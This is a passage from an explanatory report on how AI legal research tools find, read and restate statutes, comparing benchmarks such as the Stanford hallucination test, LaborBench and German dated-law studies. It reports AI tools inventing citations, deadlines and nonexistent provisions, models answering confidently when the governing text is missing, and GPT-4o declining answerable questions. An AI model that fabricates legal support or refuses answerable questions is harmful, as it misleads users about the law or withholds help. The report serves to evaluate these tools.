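|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |

Many of the questions have only two possible outcomes, so 40% is worse than guessing on those. A model that applies the old law would be expected to score this low, because the researchers chose cases where the old law gives the wrong answer. The score therefore shows how ChatGPT-5.1 does on law that has changed, not how often it is wrong about German law in general. None of its answers from memory earned full marks for legal reasoning, and it never declined to answer, although its instructions told it to decline when it lacked information. Claude declined 22 times,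 which lowered its score but would have served a real user better than a confident mistake.

Even with web search, ChatGPT-5.1 fully met the standard for applying the right version of the law in only 17% of cases, compared with 73–75% for the system in the last column. That system uses the date in the question to discard every version of a statute that was not in force then, and only afterward searches for relevant provisions. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers removed the date filter for some of the questions. A US equivalent would need dated versions of every section, which StateCodes does not have.

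An AI model graded these answers. A legal expert independently scored 192 answers from the wider study, and the expert's scores closely matched the model's, especially on whether the outcome was right.

Current law can also be the wrong law to apply. A tenant disputing a fee from two years ago, for example, usually needs the statute as it stood then. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, checked 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts and found that up to 67% cite law that has since been changed or repealed. When they gave 13 open models the current text of amended laws instead of the text that governed each case, the models' scores fell by 0.25. Scores fell by 0.79 when a repealed law was missing altogether.

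Researchers disagree about whether models have a built-in preference for newer law. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) reports a strong preference. Prior and colleagues, whose tests included 197 questions governed by older versions of German statutes, found a clear advantage for more recent cases only when the models used web search, which suggests that search engines favor newer pages. Both studies found that giving models dates helps. In the first study, simple hints about which period's law applies made the models more accurate but less certain of their answers.

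## Do tools sold or built for legal research do better?

American lawyers do most of their research on two subscription services, Lexis and Westlaw. Their owners, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, hold large collections of statutes and cases and flag cases that courts have since overturned, so their AI tools can draw on material that a general chatbot lacks. LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI in October 2023 and advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Thomson Reuters added AI-Assisted Research to Westlaw a month later, and one of its executives said that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero".

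### The Stanford test

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested those claims in the spring of 2024 by putting 202 questions to Lexis+ AI, AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters tool, which searches only the company's own practice guides. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation; 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law; 22 contained a false premise; and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers registered the questions before running them, so they could not later keep only the ones the tools got wrong.

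The researchers marked every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. Only a correct answer with proper support counted as accurate. Another marker, who had not seen the first marks, rechecked 48 answers and agreed on 85% of them.

This definition is strict about correctness and faithfulness, since one false sentence is enough for a page-long answer to count as a hallucination. But an answer that dealt with only part of the question could still count as correct.

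In one answer, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri statute that made it a crime to camp on state land without permission. It cited *Byrd v. State*, in which the Missouri Supreme Court struck that statute down. A lawyer who clicked the link would have found a real case and might have checked no further.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| AI-Assisted Research (Westlaw) | 42% | 25% | 33% |
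| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI matches Lexis+ AI in the last column only because it so often failed to give a full answer. Excluding incomplete answers, about 45% of its answers were hallucinations, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI.

The researchers also tested GPT-4 without access to sources it could search, and it hallucinated more often than any of the three legal research tools. But it answered more of the questions than the two Thomson Reuters tools did. When only direct answers were counted, those two tools were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4.

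Westlaw's error rate is partly a result of its longer answers. They averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each had more statements that could be false. Longer answers also give lawyers more to check.

The study's questions cover court decisions, federal rules and bar exam problems, and it reports no separate score for state statutes. Its results are therefore less informative about state codes than about legal research in general.

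### What the companies replied

The first version of the study covered Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI but not its AI-Assisted Research. The company had reason to object, because the "nearly zero" remark was about the omitted product, as the legal technology site LawNext pointed out in *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). The researchers answered that Thomson Reuters had refused them access to it several times, according to LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024). The company then gave them access, and the product had the highest hallucination rate of the three.

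Mike Dahn, who ran product management for Westlaw, replied to the new results in a post for Thomson Reuters. He said the tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests, in which two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. He suggested that the Stanford questions included types that customers rarely or never ask.

Some of the questions probably were unusual, since few lawyers pay for Westlaw to find out who wrote an opinion. But the tools were most accurate on false-premise questions, which are also unusual, and Magesh and colleagues found that hallucination rates stayed high on general research questions. Dropping the unusual types therefore might not bring Westlaw near 90%. The two figures may also measure different things, because Dahn's post doesn't say whether a correct answer with a bad citation passed the company's test.

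LexisNexis was happier with the study. Its *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* highlighted the product's lead over Ask Practical Law AI and said the company promised linked citations free of hallucination, "not perfection". Jeff Pfeifer, the company's chief product officer, told the trade publication Legal Dive that its own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination than the study found.

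The promise about links means only that a linked citation leads to a real document, which was also true of the Missouri answer. Magesh and colleagues note that a tool could meet this standard by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question.

They also acknowledge that they deliberately chose hard questions and that their rates do not estimate how often a lawyer's ordinary query goes wrong. The study is good evidence that retrieval had not solved hallucination, but much weaker evidence about the risk in any particular search. LexisNexis also released a new version of its tool soon after the test.

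### How STARA works

Some of the same researchers built STARA, the statute-search tool whose answers exposed gaps in the Department of Labor's tables. It is a research system, available to researchers on request. STARA uses a model to check every provision that might be relevant, one at a time, and lists those that qualify, rather than writing an answer from a few retrieved passages.

Surani and colleagues' software first splits the code into its smallest numbered units and records each one's place in the hierarchy, including the provision above it and those below it. One section of federal immigration law has eight levels. The U.S. Code comes in a digital format that marks the levels, but for most codes the software has to recognize them from patterns in the text, such as "(a)" followed by "(1)". It then groups small units and splits large ones to get pieces of about 1,000 words. In trials,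 the model often had too little context with pieces under 100 words and was unreliable with pieces over 2,000 words.

Next, the software attaches up to four things to each piece:

- the headings above it, from the title of the code down
- the definitions of any terms it uses
- the opening words of a sentence that continues in the piece
- any later text that changes its meaning, such as a proviso

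For example, one paragraph of federal foreign-relations law refers to savings from the transfer of agencies "to the Corporation". An ordinary system would give the model this paragraph and its neighbors, none of which explain what the Corporation is or why the savings are listed. STARA adds a definition from elsewhere in the chapter, which identifies the U.S. International Development Finance Corporation, and the start of the sentence, which requires the President to send Congress a reorganization plan covering the items that follow. Someone compiling a list of reports owed to Congress could not classify the paragraph correctly without those opening words.

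The software also has to work out which provisions each definition applies to. A section of San Francisco's Administrative Code, for example, defines terms "for purposes of this Chapter 41", so its definitions apply throughout that chapter but not outside it.

The user then describes what to look for, with examples if they like, and a language model turns the description into detailed criteria. An optional keyword filter can skip provisions that don't contain a chosen word, such as "tax" in a search about taxes. This saves a lot of computing but misses relevant provisions that use other words. Finally, a model (Llama 3.3 70B in the 2025 tests) compares each remaining provision with the criteria, marks it relevant or not, gives reasons and extracts details such as a penalty.

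To find out which parts help, Surani and colleagues ran STARA on federal criminal law four times and added components each time:

| What the model had | Precision | Recall | Details of the crime extracted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the provision | 0.58 | 0.990 | 28% |
| Plus detailed criteria and examples | 0.76 | 0.987 | 32% |
| Plus sentence openings and later text | 0.96 | 0.984 | 70% |
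| Plus headings, definitions and cross-references | 0.98 | 0.998 | 76% |

The simplest version already found nearly all the known crimes. The additions mostly helped the model reject provisions that only resemble crimes, such as civil penalties, and get the details right.

Putting broken sentences back together made the largest difference to the details. The evidence for attaching definitions, the last step, is weaker. Precision and extraction were measured on random samples of 50 provisions, so the gain from this step amounts to one more correct provision for precision and three more for extraction. The project website of Surani and colleagues lists the same precision, 0.96, for the last two versions. Definitions may matter more in a field like unemployment insurance, where much depends on who counts as an "employer", but this experiment did not cover that field.

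The same paper includes an early test of Westlaw's AI Jurisdictional Surveys, a separate product from AI-Assisted Research that compares the law of different jurisdictions. Asked to list all federal crimes, it found 7% of the known ones, and 41.5% of what it listed was right. It also cited 121 provisions of the U.S. Code that do not exist. STARA found 99.8% of the known crimes and more than 500 that the earlier list lacked. General-purpose research agents from Google and OpenAI found only 14% and 4% of the known crimes, but almost 90% of what they listed was right. Westlaw's product is meant to compare states, not to list every crime in one code, which partly explains why it found so few but does not excuse the invented provisions.

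### Westlaw, Lexis and STARA on the same state-law questions

The most direct evidence on state codes comes from Afane and colleagues, who in March 2026 published a comparison of STARA, Westlaw's AI Jurisdictional Surveys and the survey function of Lexis+ AI on 1,647 yes/no questions from LaborBench. The top row counts provisions as correct if the team's audit found them missing from the answer key.

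| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STARA, corrected | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| STARA | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Earlier RAG | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Lexis+ AI | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Westlaw AI | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.64 |

Neither commercial tool did better than the ordinary retrieval Hariri and Ho set up with inexpensive models from 2024. Afane and colleagues label those results as the best earlier model's, but the numbers match the average of the models Hariri and Ho tested.

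Lexis+ AI has higher accuracy than Westlaw's tool but a much lower F1 score because the two tools make opposite mistakes. Judging by the scores, Westlaw's tool answered yes about 1,190 times, so it missed few real rules, but half of those answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI answered yes only about 310 times and was usually right, but it missed about 490 of the 690 or so rules in the key.

Counting both false positives and false negatives, Lexis+ AI made about 590 errors and Westlaw about 660, so Lexis+ AI is more accurate. But most of Lexis+ AI's correct answers were "no", and F1 doesn't count correct "no" answers, so its low recall pulls its F1 score down to 0.41.

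Neither result is good. Westlaw is about as accurate as a program that always answers no. A lawyer who wants leads to check would still get more from Westlaw, because it lists nine in ten of the states that have a rule, compared with about three in ten for Lexis+ AI.

Westlaw's poor results were partly due to its input box, which accepts only 300 characters, or roughly fifty words. The researchers therefore had to condense the background that comes with each question, and that background can decide the answer. For example, whether a state defines "employer" differently from federal law depends on which differences count. Westlaw's tool answered yes for 41 states, mostly wrongly. The limit makes this an uneven test of the underlying technology, but customers had to work within it too. Lexis+ AI accepts 5,000 characters, which was enough for the full background, so its low recall has some other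 cause.

Lexis+ AI also gave different answers depending on whether the researchers surveyed every state at once or selected up to three. On 24 questions about whether states exclude certain workers, such as members of the National Guard, from unemployment insurance, 12 answers changed between the two modes. Accuracy was 66% (16 correct answers) in the full survey and 83% (20 correct answers) with three states at a time, so switching from the full survey to the smaller searches must have fixed eight errors and introduced four. Some of the changes may be due to chance, because these tools can answer the same question differently when asked twice. Westlaw's tool was consistent on the same 24 questions because it answered yes to all of them, and seven of those answers were wrong.

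STARA had advantages that a customer of either company would not have. The researchers knew what the questions were when they sorted the 40 question types into eight batches and wrote a keyword filter for each batch. A stronger language model is less likely to explain STARA's lead. If the 2026 test used the same Llama model as the 2025 test, that model was closely related to Llama 3.1 70B, which scored far lower with ordinary retrieval.

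STARA is also much slower, taking about 20 minutes to answer five questions for one state. A single question for all fifty states takes about 3.3 hours, or 50 minutes with four searches running in parallel, and the whole benchmark took days. LexisNexis' *Cut Multi-State Legal Research from Weeks to Minutes with Lexis+ AI* (2025) advertises a complete 50-state survey "in just minutes". Somebody who would otherwise spend weeks on a survey could easily wait an hour, but few people would wait that long for an answer to a passing question. The companies selling the commercial tools probably gave up some accuracy for speed, though neither has published enough about its system to confirm this.

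### Why the Vals report is more favorable

*VLAIR* (October 2025), a report from the benchmarking company Vals AI, gives a much better impression of legal AI. Several large law firms wrote 200 research questions like those they meet in practice, with model answers. Vals put the questions to ChatGPT and three smaller legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers from an American firm answered the same questions without generative AI.

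At least two other lawyers or law librarians marked each answer without knowing where it came from. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and form 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

ChatGPT was as accurate as the specialized products, at 80%. The specialized products scored six points higher on sources, so in this test the benefit of paying for a legal tool was mainly better citations. These are still useful because a lawyer can check a well-cited answer faster.

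The lawyers lost many of their points by being brief. When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofits, they gave the statutory definition and a single case, left the exceptions mostly unexplained and scored 18%. They did better where a question assumed some knowledge of the business. They saw that a question about a California remedy for sales through an "unlicensed broker" concerned securities and scored 100%, while some of the AI products answered as if it concerned real estate.

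Vals also reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 150 questions, by 31 points on average, and that where the lawyers won, they led by nine points on average. These margins imply that AI was about 20 points ahead overall, but its lead in the overall scores was only five to nine points. The overall scores are probably safer to use.

The most relevant result for state surveys is that scores were on average 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's did not fall. Only one question covered all fifty states, asking how many require hospitals to use a uniform application for financial assistance. The answer key listed Colorado, Maryland and New York as of March 2025 but noted that Colorado's law would end on July 1. Vals collected the answers in July, and ChatGPT correctly named the two states that still had such a law, but it cited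 an article and no statute. Counsel Stack timed out, and Alexi summarized a secondary source. None of the specialized products found all three states, and the lawyers scored only 55%.

The Vals and Stanford studies tested different products, and Vals ran its test more than a year later with newer models, so their seemingly conflicting results are hard to compare. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters and the other market leaders were all missing from the Vals test. Vals tests a product only with the vendor's consent and lets the vendor withdraw before publication. Companies that expect a poor score have reason to stay out, so the published results probably overstate how well the market as a whole performs. Vals also discloses that one or more of the participants are its customers.

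The Vals questions were easier in one respect, because each came with an instruction such as "Search California primary law to answer this question." The tools therefore did not have to choose the right body of law, a step where legal searches can fail. Magesh and colleagues, by contrast, sought difficult questions, including ones where courts disagree or the law had just changed.

The scoring may matter most. Vals gave partial credit. An answer that reached the right conclusion despite some factual errors could get two of three points for accuracy. If its sources were valid but not the strongest, it could get two of three for those as well. With full marks for clarity, the total would be:

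0.5 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 70%

That is one point more than the lawyers' average. The same answer would count as a hallucination under the Stanford definition because of its factual errors. A Vals accuracy score of 80% therefore doesn't mean that four in five answers were free of error.

### The two survey tools side by side in 2026

In April 2026 the University of North Carolina's law library tried a new survey feature in Protégé, the assistant in LexisNexis's current product. The library's *Coming Soon* (2026) compares the feature with Westlaw's AI Jurisdictional Surveys and with an older Westlaw survey tool that does not use generative AI. The librarians gave both AI tools the same request, for a 50-state survey on intentional infliction of emotional distress, a ground for suing someone over outrageous conduct.

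Protégé first asked them to narrow the topic, then mostly reported that it had identified no statutes or regulations. Westlaw's AI tool was faster and returned results for more states. For California, it reported that the statutes do not directly define the claim and listed other material that might be relevant, while Protégé listed nothing. For Mississippi, Protégé had an entry and Westlaw's AI tool did not. The older Westlaw tool returned results for all fifty states, probably because it relies on editor-assigned index terms and a curated list of synonyms.

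The trial had no answer key, so it can't show which tool was right. The topic was also awkward because this claim comes mostly from court decisions, so "no statutes identified" may be the correct answer for many states. A researcher who took that reply to mean the state does not recognize the claim would be badly wrong. Still, the pattern resembles the LaborBench results, with Westlaw's tool tending to include too much and the Lexis tool too little. The librarians recommend comparing tools where possible and verifying any statute by traditional research.

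Both companies have kept changing their products, and the LaborBench scores come from versions tested before March 2026. LexisNexis made Lexis+ with Protégé generally available on February 24, according to the press release in LawFuel's *LexisNexis Unveils Lexis+ with Protégé* (2026). In May, LexisNexis (2026) announced that it had added a set of legal plugins from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Thomson Reuters' *AI jurisdictional surveys*, a help page, now describes the survey tool as a skill within CoCounsel, the company's AI assistant. In June, Thomson Reuters (2026) published release notes describing an option to choose between short and expanded research answers. A short answer leaves less to check but may omit an exception. None of these sources includes an accuracy score for state statutes, so it is unclear whether the new versions have fixed the problems Afane and colleagues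 found.

Midpage's coverage has changed more than the others'. It added state statutes and regulations in July 2026, a year after Vals tested it. LawNext's *Legal Research Startup Midpage Crosses Another Threshold of Coverage* (2026) reports that the company rescans each state's websites every week and keeps earlier versions of the text. One West Virginia wage regulation is available in 39 dated versions, so a lawyer with an old wage dispute can look up the wording that applied at the time.

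## Why do systems miss or misread the governing provision?

To answer a question about a state code, a system has to search the right collection, find the governing provision, read it correctly and notice when something is missing. Tools differ in where they go wrong. In the audit by Afane and colleagues, STARA had 69 misses, where it failed to report a rule, and 46 false positives once the gaps in the answer key were filled. Westlaw's survey tool mostly had trouble with false positives. In those the auditors checked, it had usually found a provision on a related subject and read too much into it.

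### Questions and statutes use different words

One question in Housing Statute QA is whether Alabama law specifies "rebuttals" for tenants in eviction proceedings. The answer key cites five passages. One gives tenants a defense against a retaliatory eviction, and another lets them file a counterclaim. A third provides that a landlord who knowingly accepts rent after a breach usually gives up the right to end the lease for that breach. A tenant could use any of these three against an eviction, but none of the five passages contains the word "rebuttal".

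Mismatches like this are why the average word overlap in the test by Zheng and colleagues was only 0.09. The table shows Recall@10 for different searches, which is the share of questions for which the ten top-ranked passages still included at least one statute from the key.

| Search method | Question alone | Plus a guess at the rule | Plus a reasoned answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 40.8% | 51.1% | 43.4% |
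| E5-large-v2 (embeddings) | 50.6% | 52.7% | 43.8% |
| E5-mistral-7b (larger embedding model) | 65.3% | 68.8% | 64.5% |

For the middle column, GPT-3.5 first guessed which legal rule applied, and the software then searched with both the question and the guess. The invented late-fee statute, § 8-12, shows why this helps. The tenant asked about a "penalty" for paying "late". A model asked for the likely rule might write, "A landlord may charge a late fee only when rent is several days overdue." That sentence adds "fee", "rent" and "overdue", which all appear in § 8-12. Even if the guess has the wrong number of days, it can still lead to the right section, where the system can read the correct number.

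The guess helped word matching most, because embeddings already match some synonyms. Having GPT-3.5 answer the question and explain its reasoning worked less well and made E5-large-v2 perform worse, perhaps because an explanation contains fewer of the words a statute would use.

These figures are for fairly easy searches, because the software searched only the right state's law and had to find only one of the cited statutes. When it had to find all of them, the best method succeeded on 39% of questions. But the embedding models date from 2022 and 2023, and current ones may do better.

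Hariri and Ho's search did better, probably in part because they had first narrowed the collection to unemployment law. Narrowing it removes most of the irrelevant text, but someone has to do this for each subject and state.

Better search does not guarantee better answers. With BM25, adding the guessed rule raised from 15% to 19% the share of questions whose top-ranked passage was in the key, but Llama 3 8B's accuracy when reading the top passage fell from 68.2% to 67.4%.

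### Filters that remove the answer

STARA's keyword filters caused some of its misses. To pass a filter, a provision had to contain both a general term, such as "unemployment" or "benefit", and a term connected with one of the five questions in the batch. For the batch that covered nonprofit employers, the question-specific terms included "nonprofit", "religious", "charitable" and "church". An oddly worded provision that failed the filter never reached the language model. A ranking method might instead have put it in thirtieth place, where a longer list of results would still include it.

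Two questions accounted for 24 of STARA's 69 misses: whether people on benefits may look only for part-time work, and whether a state covers more nonprofit employers than federal law requires. The federal rule applies to nonprofits with four or more workers over twenty weeks, and states that go further word their rules in many different ways. Afane and colleagues mostly blame the filter. This is plausible for the nonprofit question, but some states have their part-time rules outside the statutes, where STARA could not have found them with any filter. The paper does not divide the 24 misses between these causes.

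Searching too widely can also cause errors. Both commercial tools sometimes cited employment discrimination statutes in answers about unemployment insurance, or workers' compensation provisions in answers about how to calculate benefits. Afane and colleagues suggest limiting searches to the relevant titles or chapters. But STARA also found the right provisions when it searched complete codes, so a wide search can work if the system carefully assesses each provision it retrieves.

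### Rules that continue somewhere else

Search software can also lose an exception. Some programs add a short description, written by a language model, to each passage before indexing it. *CRAwLeR* (2026), a test of legal search, includes an example from Danish public housing law. The description of one section correctly covered waiting lists for elderly people's housing and the order in which homes are allocated, but it left out the words "except per § 55". The test question was about that exception. Section 55 describes the situation in the question almost word for word, so a search could easily return § 55 without the section it modifies.

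Following citations is one way to keep such provisions together. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested this on South Korean fire-safety law with the SearchFireSafety benchmark. The law has four levels, from acts down to technical standards, and the upper levels often leave the details to the lower ones. The benchmark includes 876 questions that people sent to the National Fire Agency, with the agency's answers.

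One person asked how to measure a floor with an open corridor, to work out whether it counted as "windowless". The fire-safety decree defines a windowless floor by comparing the area of its openings with its floor area, but refers to a decree under the Building Act for the meaning of "floor area". An ordinary search easily finds the fire-safety decree because it shares the word "windowless" with the question, but can easily miss the Building Act decree, which has little in common with the question.

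Chae and colleagues' method starts with the 15 best passages from an ordinary search and gives a bonus to the passages they cite. The bonus is smaller if the citing passage cites many others, or if many passages cite the same target, since such links reveal less. With *S* for a passage's original score and *B* for its bonus, the new score is:

*S* + 0.3 × *B* × (1 − *S*)

The method mainly raises the scores of passages that the first search ranked low. With a bonus of 0.5, a score of 0.20 rises to 0.32, while a score of 0.80 rises only to 0.83.

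With one embedding model, this raised the share of relevant passages in the top ten from 48.7% to 53.3%. With a stronger model, the share rose only from 53.8% to 54.7%. The paper calls the improvement substantial, which is fair only for the weaker model. Training the stronger model on fire-safety questions helped more, raising the share to 57.3%, and citation links then added another percentage point.

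### The right subject but the wrong rule

A system may find a provision on the right subject and still misread it. When asked whether Alaska can deduct food stamp overpayments from unemployment benefits, Westlaw's tool answered yes and cited a statute that allows deductions for child support. It described the statute as covering child support but used it as evidence that the state could make other deductions too, even though permission to collect one kind of debt does not extend to every other kind.

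The answer's three other citations cover arrangements with other states and federal agencies, recovery of overpaid unemployment benefits, and debt collection within the food stamp program. Each matches part of the question, but none allows the deduction either. Westlaw's tool named 21 states that the Department of Labor had not listed for this question, and it was wrong about 20 of them.

STARA's mistake about Michigan was similar, because it read authority to share information, in Mich. Comp. Laws § 421.11, as authority to deduct money.

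Other errors came from confusing the test for receiving benefits with the formula for calculating them. New Hampshire requires earnings in at least two quarters to qualify but bases the payment on annual earnings. Lexis+ AI reported the two-quarter requirement as part of the formula. Westlaw's tool made the same mistake with an Iowa rule that compares a person's total wages with wages in their highest-earning quarter.

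Systems can also confuse provisions with similar names. Kentucky has an "extended base period" for people who lack recent wages because of a work injury. Westlaw's tool counted this as an "alternative base period", which is for anyone whose wages in the usual period are too low, even though its answer contained the words "extended base period". An unemployed Kentuckian without an injury could wrongly expect to qualify.

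Exceptions may also be narrower than they appear. Utah Code § 35A-3-603 bars the state from recovering attorney fees and costs when its own administrative error caused an overpayment. A system that reads only that subsection could report that Utah forgives the debt, when an earlier subsection requires people to repay the overpayment regardless of fault.

In some cases nothing in the cited text resembles the answer. Westlaw's tool reported that Tennessee employers can lower their unemployment tax rate with voluntary contributions if they pay within 120 days of the start of the rate year. The exact deadline makes this hallucination more convincing, but the section the tool cited, § 50-7-403, does not mention voluntary contributions or a 120-day deadline.

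Software could catch most citations to the wrong state's law, such as the two in STARA's answers, by comparing the state in the citation with the state in the question. People can make this mistake too. An appendix to the audit discusses a Colorado provision on part-time work, but the text printed under the Colorado heading appears to be from Connecticut. That text lacks the subsection the appendix discusses, and its history notes follow Connecticut's format.

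### Old rules and old cases

Codes often keep rules that no longer apply to new claims. Indiana's code, for example, still has a "high quarter" formula for claims filed before July 2012. When asked how Indiana calculates benefits, STARA reported that formula and correctly added that it was historical. The auditors counted the answer as an error, as they did an answer that gave Michigan's old formula. Both answers described the statute accurately but were wrong as answers about current law.

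Vermont's unemployment statute prints an old rule directly above its replacement. Subsection (a)(3) of section 1423 requires people claiming extended benefits to have earned at least one and a half times their wages in their best quarter, but only for benefit years that began between January 1988 and March 1993. For later years, subsection (a)(4) sets the requirement at 40 times the weekly benefit. A system that drops the dates when it shortens the text would report a rule that expired more than thirty years ago.

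*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, a 2026 paper on legal retrieval, argues that software cannot tell from similarity scores that a provision is no longer in force, because that depends on a legal event such as a repeal. An old version of a provision may differ from the new one by a single number and match the question equally well.

The German tests by Prior and colleagues showed that removing every version not in force on the date of the case solves much of this problem. But *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* notes that newer provisions sometimes apply to earlier events, for example to fill a gap in the old law or protect people's rights better. In those cases, a strict date filter would remove the provision the system needs.

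### Rules outside the collection and unclear questions

Utah, Oregon and Nevada set their rules on part-time work search in regulations or agency policy. For these states, a "no" from STARA could be right about the statutes it searched and still mislead someone who wanted to know whether they could claim benefits.

STARA made the opposite error for Wyoming, answering that the state offers an alternative base period. Wyoming's statute defines the usual base period and lets a state commission specify another twelve-month period by regulation. The auditors marked the answer wrong because the power to create an alternative does not mean that one exists. The regulations might settle the question, but STARA did not have them. A better answer would have explained what the statute permits and told the reader to check the regulations.

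Sometimes the question is ambiguous. Colorado allows people to look only for part-time work if they have medical documentation of an impairment that prevents full-time work. Afane and colleagues count this as a "yes" to whether part-time work search is acceptable, but for a healthy person the answer under this provision is no. The question about definitions of "employer" is also ambiguous if a state differs from federal law only in its exemptions for farm workers.

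Afane and colleagues recommend that survey questions specify a date, whether expired rules count, and how to treat exceptions. The same details would help members of the public who ask a chatbot a question.

### When the key provision is missing

If the search fails, the safest response is to say that the available text does not settle the question. Chae and colleagues tested whether models do this. They had GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions about pairs of linked provisions, then removed those that a model could answer from the first provision alone, which left 3,395 questions. Each model answered every question twice, once with both provisions and once with only the first. When a model had only the first provision, the correct choice was "Cannot be answered with the given information."

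| Model | Right answer with both provisions | Declined when the second was missing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 72% |
| Qwen3-32B | 86% | 54% |
| Exaone 3.5 7.8B | 82% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79% | 51% |
| HyperCLOVA X 14B | 84% | 43% |

The models answered about equally well when given the full text, but they differed greatly in how often they detected that something was missing. A test that always supplies the right provisions would not reveal this difference. GPT-4o was so cautious that it also declined 13% of the questions when it had everything it needed. It may have had an advantage because it wrote the questions.

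Chae and colleagues then gave the two Qwen models further training on legal text. Both became more accurate when given the full text or no text, but they less often declined to answer when the key provision was missing. The researchers conclude that legal training makes models more likely to hallucinate in this situation.

The test cannot show how many of those answers were false, because it marks any choice other than "cannot be answered" as wrong, even one that is correct under the missing rule. The models chose the right answer 56–67% of the time with no text, so some of their unsupported answers were probably correct, and further legal training would make correct guesses more common. But these answers still lacked support in the supplied text, the only source the models were supposed to use, so a reader would have no provision to check them against.

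### Which failures better models should reduce

Better models should make fewer mistakes such as confusing child support with food stamps, because the statute contains the words that distinguish the two. In Prior and colleagues' tests on older versions of German law, with statutes filtered by date, DeepSeek V3.2 reached the right outcome on 44–50% of the questions about a single provision, and Claude Opus 4.5 on 79–81%. Part of the gap may come from the search, since each model also helped choose which statutes to read.

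Even a strong model needs the right version of the law. In one question, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking an available judge. The order was unlawful then, but the law changed that August to allow such orders. Claude Opus 4.5, answering from memory, reached the right outcome on only 35% of 113 such questions, partly because it declined to answer 25 of them.

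Better search models should also match everyday words to legal terms more reliably, as the results for E5-mistral-7b suggest. But they cannot find Nevada's part-time rule in a collection that has only statutes, or determine whether someone asking about Indiana's formula has a claim from 2011. A stronger model could prompt the user for the date or warn that it has not searched the regulations, but it would still need the regulations, the dated versions of the code and the missing facts to answer these questions.

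## What is gained and lost between quoting a statute and restating it?

Once a system finds the right provision, it can copy the text, put it in plainer words, or apply it to the user's situation and reply "yes". *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) defines five forms of answer, which range from extractive (the source's own words) to abstractive (words that reshape, shorten or add to the source).

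### Five forms of answer

The definitions compare one sentence of an answer, *u*, with the passages cited for it, *Q*. The arrow in *Q* ⇒ *u* means that if the passages are true, the sentence must be true too, so it adds no information to them. The double arrow in *Q* ⇔ *u* means that the passages must also be true if the sentence is, so both give the same information.

| Form | What the sentence does | Relation to the source |
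|---|---|---|
| Extractive | Reproduces one passage as it stands | *u* = *q*, the only passage in *Q* |
| Quoted | Joins word-for-word quotations with a few linking words | *Q* ⇔ *u*, and *u* includes every quotation |
| Paraphrased | Rewords the passages without adding or removing anything | *Q* ⇔ *u* |
| Entailed | Can also leave things out and draw conclusions | *Q* ⇒ *u* |
| Abstractive | Can also add claims that have no source | *Q* ⇒ the cited part of *u* |

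A page of search results is extractive because it quotes its sources, and a chatbot's reply without citations is abstractive because it restates information in new words. Most research on AI citations aims for the entailed form, in which each statement follows from the sources it cites.

A quoted answer is easier to check than a restated one, because the reader only has to find the words in the source and make sure that the context doesn't change their meaning. With a restatement, the reader also has to decide whether the new wording means the same thing as the original.

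### One Colorado statute in five forms

Suppose the owner of a flower stall in Denver has a helper who works on 25 Saturdays a year and earns $50 each time. The stall has no other staff. The owner asks an AI system, "Am I an employer under Colorado's unemployment insurance law?"

The definition is in § 8-70-113 of the Colorado Revised Statutes. Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 8-70-113*, an unofficial copy marked as current through fall 2025, has two tests for an ordinary business, which needs to pass only one. The first is whether it paid at least $1,500 in wages in any calendar quarter of this year or last year. The stall fails that test because the helper earns only $1,250 in the whole year. The second is whether it had at least one person at work for part of the day on twenty days in either year, each in a different calendar week. The stall passes that test because the helper works twenty-five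 Saturdays.

An **extractive** system returns paragraph (1)(a) of the section with a link. The wording needs no checking, but the owner has to work out which test applies. The paragraph also opens with an expired rule, under which anyone who employed a person "at any time" between 1986 and 1998 was generally an employer. A search result that cut off after that rule would quote the statute accurately but show only expired law.

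An answer that quotes the statute could read, "An employer is an employing unit that employed 'at least one individual' for part of the day 'on each of twenty days' in this calendar year or the last, 'each day being in a different calendar week'." The owner can find all three quoted phrases in the statute within seconds, but still has to apply them to the stall.

Paraphrased, the rule reads, "You are an employer if, in at least twenty different weeks of this calendar year or of last year, you had someone working for you for at least part of a day." This is easier to read, but to check it, the owner has to see that twenty days in twenty different weeks is the same as one day in each of twenty weeks. The owner also has to know whether "you" covers everyone the statute calls an "employing unit", which is defined separately in § 8-70-114.

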